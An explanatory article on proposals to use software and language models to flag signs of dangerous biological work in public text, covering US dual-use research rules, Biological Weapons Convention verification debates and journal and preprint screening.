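# Automated monitoring of open online discussion for signs of dangerous biological work

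## Dual-use biology, open sources and a treaty without inspectors

Automated monitoring of open online discussion uses software to search public text, such as scientific papers, forum threads and social media posts, for possible signs of dangerous biological work for a person to review. This work may be an attempt to build a biological weapon, or legitimate research whose results would help somebody else build one. Officials and analysts have suggested that artificial intelligence could help detect weapons programmes or check that states comply with the international ban on biological weapons. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a policy paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, judged these ideas "largely untested" and in some cases politically contentious.

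### Dual-use research and the US rules

Biologists call research dual-use when it has a legitimate purpose but its results could also help someone cause harm. In the best-known example, announced in 2011, scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that bird flu researchers voluntarily halted their work for a time during the row that followed. The argument over funding lasted much longer. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of a scientists' group at an arms-control centre, dated its end to December 2017, when the US health department issued rules for deciding whether to fund similar experiments.

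Much of microbiology is dual-use in the loose sense, so oversight needs a narrower class. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research of concern, or DURC, as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be misapplied, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably" means that specialists in the field see a more than trivial likelihood of that outcome. If they think it technically possible but highly unlikely, the research falls outside the definition.

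A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is one that experiments have made likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. The experiments may have made it more transmissible or more virulent, or weakened the protection that people's existing immunity gives against it. The term refers to the pathogen itself, whereas DURC refers to a kind of research. Viruses that circulate in nature are not PEPPs, however dangerous they are.

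These definitions could be applied without any monitoring. Under the 2024 design, the researcher made the first assessment at the proposal stage, a committee at the university or institute checked it, and the funding agency decided. For PEPP work, the agency's parent department would also review the proposal. They could all see the experimental plan and ask questions about it, unlike an outside reader who comes across the same work as a finished abstract.

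The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month the White House issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, roughly meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and promised new restrictions within months. Research institutions had by then drawn up plans and procedures to follow the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced its first measures on 7 May in its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June it adopted an interim definition and told grantees that it would end or suspend funding for work that met the definition, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) bulletin. In September 2025 the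 magazine Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement policy.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 policy and moved from lists of agents to a judgement of risk. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for research in countries, or with foreign institutions and individuals, that the government considers a concern. Projects that might amount to dangerous gain-of-function research go to a single independent review body, which recommends whether to fund them.

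Most of these arrangements did not yet exist when the policy appeared. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept the suspended projects on hold until agencies had written their guidance and the review body existed. The policy allowed 120 days for the guidance and 90 for the body, making them due by 17 November and 18 October 2026. In September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still showed the projects as paused. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such work, thought the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

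The change makes it harder to automate the search for dangerous work. Software can match a text against a list of named agents fairly mechanically, but competent people will disagree about whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", as the new definition requires. The rules also bind only those who take federal money. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and the U.S. government acknowledged that stopping the research altogether would need further legislation. Outsiders can see what privately funded and foreign laboratories do largely through what they publish, patent or post.

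Officials left publication almost unrestricted. They suggested that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts that may describe dangerous gain-of-function work. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, states that the government does not mean to impede basic or applied research or its publication. Officials also announced an interagency group to "monitor advancements" at the intersection of biology and AI, which means following a scientific field. The policy contains no programme for reading what individuals write.

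### Open sources, preprints and flags

Open sources are information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as papers, patents, news, public posts and trade data. In biology, an important open source is the preprint, a scientific paper posted online before other specialists review it for a journal. Preprint servers such as bioRxiv, which covers biology, work faster than journals and check less, so they offer the earliest public view of much new research, in a uniform format that software can easily collect. Forum threads are harder to use because they are short, informal, often pseudonymous, and full of jokes and half-remembered facts.

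A large language model, an AI system that processes and generates text, can be used to classify documents. An operator describes a category in ordinary words, gives the model that description with each document in the collection, and asks for a label or a score. The operator also chooses a threshold, and any document that scores above it is automatically flagged for human review. A flag is not a finding of wrongdoing. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, for example, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a model score the titles and abstracts of bioRxiv preprints from zero to five against categories based largely on the 2024 US rules.

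Unlike keyword search, a model responds to the meaning of a passage. It can usually distinguish a history of medieval plague from a laboratory report, even if both name the same bacterium. But it has only the text and general knowledge from its training, and it cannot contact the laboratory to check. Its scores depend on how the operator worded the category, and it may score the same abstract differently on a second run. The operator also chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more real cases but flags more harmless ones.

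A flag means only that a text crossed a threshold somebody set. A signal is something observable that makes dangerous work more likely, and many flags contain no signal. The strength of a signal depends on how often the feature appears where dangerous work is under way, compared with how often it appears elsewhere. Suppose that nine in ten harmless papers on some pathogen mention a certain technique, and that nine in ten papers from a dangerous project would mention it too. The ratio is one, so the mention is no evidence of danger, however alarming it looks. If only one in ten harmless papers mentioned it, the ratio would be nine, and a mention would multiply the odds that a paper came from a dangerous project by nine. Odds of one in a million would rise to only nine in a million.

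### What a text can reveal

A text may reveal its subject, its technical content, and its author's capability and intent. People arguing about monitoring often shift from one of these to another without saying so.

Software can identify a document's subject fairly reliably, such as whether a paper concerns influenza transmission or a post mentions a toxin. Grading the technical content is harder, because a specialist has to judge how specific the detail is and whether it adds anything to what textbooks already contain. The grade also depends on which part of the document the software reads, since titles and abstracts usually omit the methods, where most of the usable detail is.

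Capability means that the author could do the work, which takes skill, equipment, materials, money and somewhere to do it. A paper that reports experimental results from a named laboratory is good evidence that the people there can do what they describe. A confident forum post is very weak evidence, since its author may have copied it or had a chatbot write it. Capability is also common, because tens of thousands of people do demanding microbiology for a living.

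Investigators most want to know an author's intent, but a text is a poor guide to it. Readers have to check a stated purpose against other evidence, such as who pays for the work, who supervises it, what the laboratory keeps in its freezers, and whether it lets visitors in. The lack of a stated purpose doesn't prove good or bad intent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that their flags map the availability of information rather than anyone's capability or intent.

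### Documents, persons and outbreaks

Document screening assesses a text's content regardless of who wrote it, while monitoring of persons means collecting and linking what identifiable people publish or post over time. Both can use the same software and websites, and an operator can move from one to the other simply by sorting the results by author. Screening can identify a manuscript that needs a biosecurity review before publication. Detecting a shift in someone's interests would require a record of that person built up over months, so the operator would have to keep files on a great many people who have done nothing wrong.

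Outbreak detection is a third activity, often mentioned alongside the other two. Public-health agencies scan news and online reports for signs that people or animals are already ill. At first, it doesn't matter to them whether nature, an accident or an attacker caused the illness. Doctors can examine the patients and eventually establish whether an alert was right, whereas a suspicion about what a stranger intends to do may never be confirmed or ruled out.

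A public-health laboratory might publish a paper describing how a dangerous virus infects cells. The paper would score near the top on everything that software detects well, because its subject is sensitive, its technical content is high, and the laboratory has clearly shown that it can do the work. Yet the laboratory has a public mandate, funders and safety committees, and it put its name to the results. Screening the paper may still be useful, because a reviewer might reasonably ask whether every detail needs to be in print. The answer would concern the text and cast no suspicion on the researchers, since dual-use research of concern (DURC) is by definition a class of legitimate research.

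Suppose a student asks on a forum how a certain toxin works and why it is so hard to treat. The subject matches what the monitoring looks for, but the post has almost no technical content and, if anything, shows what the student does not know. The student's intent is unclear, because coursework, research for a television drama, idle curiosity and, very occasionally, a harmful purpose would all produce the same words. Rereading the post will not settle this, so the obvious next step is to look up what else the student has written. Doing so turns document screening into monitoring of a person, based on a question that a good teacher would welcome.

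In the third case someone posts that they will release a disease at a named event. The post declares an intent, sincerely or not, but it may have no scientific content, and it isn't evidence of capability, since most people who write such things could not carry them out. A system that ranks texts by technical detail would put it far below the laboratory's paper and perhaps below the student's question. Recognizing that it matters takes no biological expertise, and the police should handle it like any other threat of violence, by finding out who wrote it and whether they mean it. That inquiry starts from a specific act, so it doesn't require a standing file on everyone who discusses disease.

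A single "danger" score would therefore mix up cases that call for different responses. The paper calls for an editor, the question probably calls for nobody, and the threat calls for the police.

### A treaty that judges purpose

The international ban makes this difficulty worse and also explains much of the interest in monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. Its member states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep a biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing). Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty does not list forbidden microbes. A state may grow a lethal bacterium to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

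Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, defend this way of drafting. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers gene editing and AI-designed pathogens without amendment, decades after diplomats wrote it. The drawback, they add, is that intent is extremely hard to prove. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that the treaty can be used to condemn a malicious product but does not address the earlier activities that made it possible. Monitoring papers and posts would pick up those earlier activities.

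Other arms-control treaties use inspectors to resolve such doubts. The BWC has no body to check compliance and no routine inspections. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added legally binding checks collapsed in 2001, and a working group of member states is still discussing what might replace it. In the meantime, states rely on confidence-building measures, which are annual reports that each member is asked to submit on its own relevant activities. Giordano notes that these reports vary in quality and that participation is uneven.

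Accusations therefore tend to go unresolved. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest over its fields from an aircraft, and at the meetings that followed members could not agree whether the treaty covered insects. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had evidence of US-backed weapons programmes in Ukraine, a claim other countries rejected as disinformation. Bijl and colleagues use both episodes to show how the lack of any binding means of investigation leaves such disputes to politics.

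Open sources look attractive because a government or university group can study another country's papers, patents and procurement notices without a treaty amendment, a visa or that country's consent. They might also reveal something about private actors, whom the BWC reaches only indirectly because it binds states. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt domestic controls to keep non-state groups from acquiring biological weapons.

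Compliance with the treaty depends on the purpose of the work, which published text shows least well. Bijl and colleagues try to avoid this problem by grading laboratories on their conduct rather than their intent, for instance on how well they supervise staff and how open they are to outside review. They would still rely on inspectors visiting the site, and would add publicly available data where possible.

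## Who has proposed what

Before language models could read open sources at scale, researchers suggested that such sources might partly make up for the lack of inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In *Can everyone help verify the bioweapons convention?*, Jeremias and Himmel (2016) asked whether the public could help with verification. The BWC then had 175 members, of which about 40 per cent took part in its voluntary reporting and some 30 made their reports public. Anyone with an internet connection, however, could consult a wide range of other information about compliance. Jeremias and Himmel wanted people with some expertise to sort this material and turn it into "productive questions" for the convention and its members.

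The scheme needs no one's permission, but no one is obliged to answer its volunteers' questions. Only member states of the Biological Weapons Convention can call for consultations (Article V) or complain to the UN Security Council (Article VI). A volunteer's question goes no further unless a government or newspaper takes it up.

The US State Department had already paid for a trial of monitoring software. Holden and Holliday explained the reason for it, which was that satellites and large radars suit missile silos and nuclear test sites, but treaty monitors now look for far smaller things. The money came from the Key Verification Assets Fund, which Congress set up to support treaty-monitoring technology. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, worked with Recorded Future, a company that analyses web data. Their software collected text in several languages from news,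 social media and other web sources, extracted events and dates, and linked mentions of the same people, places and events across documents over time.

The team tested the software on events that could stand in for a treaty violation or an attack: the H7N9 bird flu outbreak in China, a mass death of pigs in Shanghai, and a fungal meningitis outbreak in the United States. Social media carried the first reports of H7N9, and the software could roughly estimate how lethal the virus was from reports of hospital admissions and deaths. For the pig deaths, it tracked how quickly the Chinese authorities ruled out H7N9. The team then analyzed the pork market and American worries about a Chinese company's purchase of the largest US pork producer, topics not closely related to arms control.

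All three test cases were outbreaks in which people or animals were visibly ill or dead, so journalists and relatives had plenty to write about. A secret laboratory that has made nobody ill gives the public nothing comparable to report. The trial therefore provides evidence about outbreak detection, but little about whether the same software could find a weapons programme.

### The US initiative

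On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to make countries comply with the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, examined the recording in his blog post *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026). He concluded from Trump's delivery that the promise was scripted, and so probably had the whole administration behind it, but that the remarks about AI that followed were improvised. The White House and the State Department published no accompanying plan.

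The promise surprised specialists because the United States had itself rejected the draft protocol in 2001. The subject then stayed off the formal agenda until 2022. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, described the American response to other countries' appeals in those years as tepid and ambiguous. Russia, which has often obstructed the treaty's business, quickly called Trump's idea "brilliant".

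The public heard nothing further for more than two months, and outside commentators offered their own versions of the idea. James Revill's *How AI can—and cannot—improve verification of the Biological Weapons Convention* appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 6 October 2025, thirteen days after the speech. Zanders listed it among the pieces that took up the idea with some caution and outlined how software might help.

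The follow-up was a lunchtime side event on 15 December, during the annual meeting of member states in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, gave the main speech, and officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy joined him. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), listed three discussion questions, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?"

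DiNanno said AI could improve the confidence-building measures (the treaty's annual reports) and help governments fill them in. It could also flag potentially problematic research, improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and help individual countries watch supply chains, detect a biological incident early and work out who was responsible. Flagging research is the use closest to monitoring papers and posts, but in Zanders's account DiNanno did not explain what the software would read or who would receive the flags.

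DiNanno discussed verification only in the last paragraph of the speech, which called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. A representative of a non-governmental organization then asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, establish that it worked and keep states' confidence in it. According to Zanders, the speakers avoided the questions. Zanders concluded that Trump's phrase had no concrete concept behind it, and that most of the suggested uses concerned national implementation and preparedness.

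Zanders acknowledges having been sceptical from the start, but the criticism rests largely on things that others can check, such as the lack of a working paper, a fact sheet or any published explanation of the system. In Washington's favour, Zanders could recall only three earlier occasions on which an American official of DiNanno's rank or higher had addressed a BWC meeting, so somebody in the administration thought the subject important enough to send a senior official.

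Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had accepted the technical objections before the side event took place. He wrote that AI would be no panacea, and that some specialists increasingly doubted that true verification was possible, because the same equipment and processes serve both medicine and weapons. But he argued that delegates should have been using the speech to gain high-level American attention instead of examining its details. They could, for example, ask Washington to supply poorer members with AI tools for biomedical research and for their annual reports, which would help those countries and promote American technology. His argument for seeking the administration's support does not depend on anyone building a verification system.

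### The negotiations in 2026

The obvious place to pursue the idea was the working group that member states set up in 2022 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The group works by consensus, so one delegation can hold up the text. It missed its goal of finishing in December 2025 and continued into 2026.

Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the talks, described the February session in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegations agreed that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should create another group open to all members to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States proposed concentrating on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. Many others wanted verification to apply more widely, including some who wanted it to cover Article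 X, under which states help one another with peaceful biology.

Some delegations also held that verification works only if every measure is legally binding, while others thought a mixture of binding and voluntary measures might have merit. Much of the monitoring that analysts propose would be voluntary, because reading published papers doesn't require a treaty. A state that regards only binding measures as real verification would have little reason to accept such monitoring as a substitute.

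Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft at the August session. The only working paper when that session opened was from Iran, on attacks on medical and biological facilities. The US positions on verification in Guthrie's reports concern its scope and legal form, which delegates would have to settle with or without AI. The United States announced an interagency group on AI and biology in July, but the group's job is not to check whether states obey a treaty.

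By the end of August delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on a paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. In its commentary *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, described controls on transferring biological materials and technology as deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned the August session that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

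The last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report before the annual meeting of member states on 14–16 December. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Success would bring a mandate for more talks, in which states could consider verification methods, possibly including AI. The chair has already looked for ways to let the 2027 conference put some decisions into effect at once, because they might otherwise have to wait for the next conference in 2032.

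### Designs for a system

Others have said more than the US government about how a system might work. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) propose assigning the monitoring to a treaty body, which could be the BWC's small support unit or a new independent office. Its staff would combine open sources with revised versions of the treaty's annual reports and with what governments already report to the World Health Organization and under Security Council Resolution 1540.

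The body would then grade each state on a scale from "in compliance", through "in process of building compliance", to "purposeful non-compliance". Zakaria and Naik rejected a simple yes or no because some states fall short for lack of money or laboratories. Those states would receive help, and any state could appeal its grade. The lowest grade is the weak point because it requires a finding about intent. Outsiders can often document a shortage of safety rules, but the body would need evidence beyond public text before calling it purposeful.

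*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in the student-run Georgetown Security Studies Review, proposes a voluntary one-year pilot with no laboratory visits. Software would analyze states' public annual reports together with other public data, such as laws, budgets, patents and scientific papers. Human analysts would treat any flag only as a lead. The state concerned would receive a notice with the reasons and have time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, other members could use the consultations that Article V of the convention already allows.

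The pilot would also add a few machine-readable fields to the reporting forms, improve the treaty's online portal, and fund templates, translation and small grants so that poorer states could take part. Its operators would publish summaries for policymakers but keep the code and models private, so a flagged government would find it hard to check how the software had reached its result.

Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests judging the pilot by whether reports became more complete and consistent, how many clarifying exchanges the leads prompted and how these ended, how many states joined, and whether participants found it fair and not too burdensome. None of these measures would directly show how often a lead was justified. The outcome of the exchanges comes closest, but two governments can end an exchange politely without resolving the original doubt. The pilot might therefore show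 that states will tolerate such a system without showing that its leads are justified.

Writing from the US National Defense University, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) saw a use for AI in spotting patterns and anomalies in research, procurement networks, satellite images and other open sources. In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, they would require purpose-built software, open and auditable methods, and continuing human oversight. They also made the system's legitimacy depend on cooperation among many states and on international standards, so a system that one government built and ran alone would not meet their conditions.

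Smith and colleagues saw a more practical use inside national governments. An official preparing a country's annual Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) report could use software to compare the draft with earlier years and flag a laboratory whose details had changed or a law that no longer matched its citation. The official would check each flag and make any corrections before sending the report. Some export-licensing offices already use software in a similar way. This approach would avoid most of the diplomatic trouble because no country would be judging another, but it would find only mistakes and omissions in what a government had chosen to declare. Smith and colleagues knew of no state that had used AI tools for its BWC reporting as of March 2026.

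The schemes differ in who holds the flag and what that person can do with it.

| Proposal | Operator | Material | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremias and Himmel | Anyone with some expertise | Public information of all kinds | A question to a government or to the convention |
| DiNanno's list, in The Trench | Unspecified | Research, otherwise unspecified | Unspecified |
| Zakaria and Naik | A treaty body | Open sources, annual reports, and reports to other UN bodies | A grade, with help or an appeal |
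| Georgetown Security Studies Review | A voluntary pilot within the treaty | Public annual reports and other public data | Human review, notice, written reply, then consultations |
| Smith and colleagues | Each government, for its own reports | That government's records and past reports | Correction by an official |

### Objections and replies

The first objection concerns the data. Smith and colleagues thought the sources that advocates usually mention, including social media and preprint servers, were incomplete, dependent on context and easy to misread. They accepted that AI could in theory search scientific papers, satellite images and annual reports for anomalies worth a closer look. But peaceful and prohibited biology often look the same from the outside, so a system would struggle to be reliable, to link its findings to a responsible party, and to produce evidence of a violation.

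Advocates reply that people would still make the decisions. Annett and colleagues want the software to support human judgement, and the Georgetown article describes leads that help a state decide whether a question is worth asking. This partly answers the objection, since asking a question requires less evidence than making an accusation. But a government may take the question as an accusation anyway, and after the dispute over Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine, newspapers may report even a polite query as one.

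The second objection is that the software would flag more work from countries that publish more openly. Suppose two countries do equally harmless research, but scientists in one post 10,000 papers a year where the software can read them, and scientists in the other post 500. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless papers, the first country gets 100 flags and the second gets five, so a ranking by flags would single out the more open country. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that its own proposed system might over-flag open, usually wealthier states and miss much of what happens in countries with few public records.

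Most of the annual reports are also closed to the public. The article cites figures from the treaty's support unit showing that 113 of the 189 member states submitted reports in 2025, and 74 of them restricted access. That leaves 39 public reports, from about one member in five. In 2016 the share was about one in six, according to Jeremias and Himmel's figures. The share of members submitting any report grew faster, from about 40 per cent to about 60 per cent.

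How much the system can read therefore depends on who operates it. Restricted reports are open to other member states, so a treaty body or a government could in principle use all 113. A university or a group of volunteers would have only the 39 public reports, and so would examine only the states that had chosen to publish. Those states might reasonably ask what they had gained by publishing. If they then restricted their reports too, monitoring would have reduced the transparency it depends on.

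A missing report looks the same whether a government is hiding something or its only responsible official has just changed jobs, and the pattern of reporting gives little reason for suspicion. Smith and colleagues counted 60 states that had reported every year since 2020 and 76 that had reported in some of those years. Another 53 had sent nothing in that period, including 35 that had never reported since the practice began in 1987. Studies of the treaty attribute most of the gaps to overstretched offices and lost institutional memory, more than to political resistance.

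Adding other official sources would fill only some of the gaps. Of the 193 UN member states, 185 have sent the initial report that Resolution 1540 requires, 124 have added further information, and 38 have submitted action plans for implementing the resolution. Zakaria and Naik would address this partly by grading weak capacity separately from bad faith, and the Georgetown pilot would do so partly through grants and translation. Both approaches would probably bring in more reports, but neither would do much about the difference in scientific output between countries. Zakaria and Naik would check states with greater research capability more intensively, because a country with more advanced laboratories could do more harm. The largest open research systems would therefore face more scrutiny by design.

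The hardest objection is that the Biological Weapons Convention gives states no agreed way to assess an AI system's result, contest it or act on it. States have not agreed which data to use, how to test a model or how far its reasoning must be open to inspection. Smith and colleagues concluded that under these conditions AI might deepen the disagreements it was supposed to settle. An accused government could blame the data, the model or the country that built it, and there would be no neutral body to decide whether it was right.

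Zakaria and Naik's appeals and the Georgetown pilot's written replies address this directly, and they are the most useful parts of either proposal. A right of reply would let a laboratory explain an odd-looking project, and let a government try to show that somebody had planted the material behind a flag. But the member states have to create the procedure by consensus, and in December 2026 they were still negotiating whether the next group could discuss binding measures.

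A single government could avoid the wait by scanning public sources on its own authority, without a vote in Geneva. It could act on anything it flagged through its own diplomats or intelligence services. But other states would have no agreed way to challenge the result, and they could dismiss it as another accusation from a rival.

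## Screening scientific papers, by editors and by AI

Journal editors have screened papers for security risks since the early 2000s, and preprint servers have done so for about a decade. No treaty requires this screening, and in most cases no law does either. Editors and servers have nearly always published the papers that worried them. Anyone who proposes using AI for this screening therefore has to explain what should happen when it flags a paper that experienced specialists would let through.

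### Two decades of editors' decisions

In February 2003, the Journal Editors and Authors Group, which included the editors of *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), agreed on a *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The group accepted that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case it should "be modified, or not be published". They also promised to keep printing enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. According to Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, more than 20 publishers backed the statement, and some observers saw it as an attempt to avoid heavy-handed US regulation. The two promises conflict in the most important cases, because the detail needed to check an experiment also makes it possible to copy it.

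Few journals turned the statement into rules. Researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences later surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article, reports that 7.7 per cent of those (about twelve journals) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8 per cent (nine) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term. In 2021, *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, by Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, reported that still only a minority of life-science journals had written policies.

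The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the more elaborate systems. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the society's 16 journals handle a manuscript. Software searches the text for worrying words and phrases, including names from the US government's list of regulated agents, and a person separately works through a set of questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reads the manuscript and may consult a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government. ASM's referees can also tick a box to alert the editor, according to the trade magazine Science Editor.

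By February 2023 ASM had never rejected a manuscript, or removed anything from one, because of dual-use concerns, though it had published some such manuscripts with an accompanying editorial. Perhaps dangerous manuscripts are so rare that its 16 microbiology journals never received one that deserved blocking. Or perhaps editors who believe in open publication set the threshold for blocking so high that no manuscript meets it. Authors who know that a journal checks for such concerns may also resolve them with their own institution before submitting.

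Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without knowing what the committee discussed, and reviewers of this kind have seldom described their work. *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 article, reports that several bodies called for risk reviews in the 2000s and some British funders adopted them, but that there was little public explanation of how anyone carried them out. When ASM's editors described their procedure, Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, welcomed it as practical information that other journals could use.

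Editors came under the most pressure over the H5N1 bird flu experiments. By late 2011, two research groups had submitted papers on these experiments to *Nature* and *Science*. The NSABB first advised the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In 2012 it reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, and both journals published the papers in full. The Dutch group also had to get an export licence from its government.

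US policy left little room for the compromise the board first suggested. A 1985 Reagan administration directive treats the results of fundamental research as either open or classified. As *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains, nobody could sensibly classify work scientists had done in open laboratories, and the government could not insist on a redacted version unless it invoked export controls. Editors have mostly handled such papers the same way ever since. They publish everything, ask the authors for more about their safety precautions, and often add an editorial on why the work is useful.

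Disputes over the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, an H7N1 flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox also ended in publication, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*. An exception came in 2014, when two papers on a new botulinum toxin omitted information about the gene sequences after discussions among editors, authors and branches of the US government, according to Smith and Sandbrink (2022) in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*.

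Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the DURC label had failed in its main purpose of identifying research that needs extra scrutiny. They also observed that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. Screening manuscripts can do very little about accidents, because the experiments are over by the time the paper arrives.

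### What preprint servers check

For many preprints, the server's screening is the first check on the finished paper. bioRxiv (2022) described a two-step process. First, staff check that the submission is complete and is a research article, and software checks the text for plagiarism against material already online. Then a volunteer who runs a research group considers whether the manuscript is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. Doubtful cases go to the server's own team, and sometimes to its founders or outside advisers. Most papers complete screening in 24 to 48 hours.

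bioRxiv turns away about 5 per cent of submissions. That figure covers every reason, including papers outside biology and articles of the wrong type, so it reveals nothing about how often the volunteers worry about weapons. The example of a harmful paper that bioRxiv gives is one disputing the link between tobacco and cancer.

Its sister server for health research, medRxiv (2022), follows the same two steps, with clinicians and other health professionals as the volunteers, and allows two to four days for screening. Its guidance to authors lists dual-use research of concern among the material it screens for.

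Smith and Sandbrink compared the public policies of large preprint servers. They found that medRxiv had declined work on pathogens of pandemic potential, then began accepting papers on SARS-CoV-2 because knowledge about new variants needed to spread quickly. bioRxiv stated that it checked for biosecurity risks, but Smith and Sandbrink could find no public explanation of what counted as one. They thought several viral-engineering papers on the server suggested a fairly permissive standard. In *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017), microbiologists had already asked servers to adopt and publish clear policies on dual-use research. *Systematic examination of preprint platforms*, a 2020 review, found that 33 of 44 biomedical platforms gave some details of how they screened articles.

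bioRxiv's co-founder Richard Sever (2026), in *The Story behind the Science*, recalled that critics during the pandemic called the servers irresponsible for posting COVID papers at all, and censors for declining any. The team worried about papers that predicted, from computer modelling alone, that some existing drug would treat the disease, because readers might rush to buy it. In the end they excluded every paper of that type. A blanket rule is easier to defend to an angry author than a judgement about one manuscript, though it also shuts out whatever good papers the category contains.

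### The bioRxiv study

Sharma and colleagues published the study in May 2026 and describe it as ongoing. They used only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025, all of which had already passed bioRxiv's check. They first applied a keyword filter built from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. The filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent.

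Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent preprints that passed a filter. They describe the work as a screening of 52,000 preprints, but the model scored fewer than one in fifty of them.

GPT-4.1 gave each paper a score from zero to five on 17 criteria. Nine concerned DURC and three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). The team devised the other five, which it called governance criteria, to measure how much practical detail an abstract reveals. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team averaged the scores. Any paper that averaged three or more on at least one criterion was flagged.

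The screening flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 were flagged for DURC, 142 for PEPP and 53 for governance. Fifty-six met both the DURC and PEPP thresholds, and 13 met all three. The totals imply that 168 of the 232, nearly three-quarters, were flagged under only one heading. The most common DURC flags concerned the range of species a pathogen can infect (35 papers) and the tissues it attacks (31 papers), both of which virologists routinely study to understand disease.

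GPT-4.1 flagged 23 per cent of the papers it scored, but the keyword filter had already selected those papers for their subject. If the model had flagged the other 1,361 filtered papers at the same rate, the total would have been about 550, or roughly 1 per cent of the collection. Over two years, that is five or six papers a week on a server that was posting about 500 a week. A small team of specialists could read that many, so the number of flags would not be the main obstacle at this scale.

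The PEPP count is probably too high. One of the study's three PEPP criteria was whether the pathogen could spread widely among people, and a high score on that criterion alone was enough to flag a paper. The 142 flagged papers could therefore include work on unmodified pandemic viruses, which the 2024 policy does not count as PEPPs.

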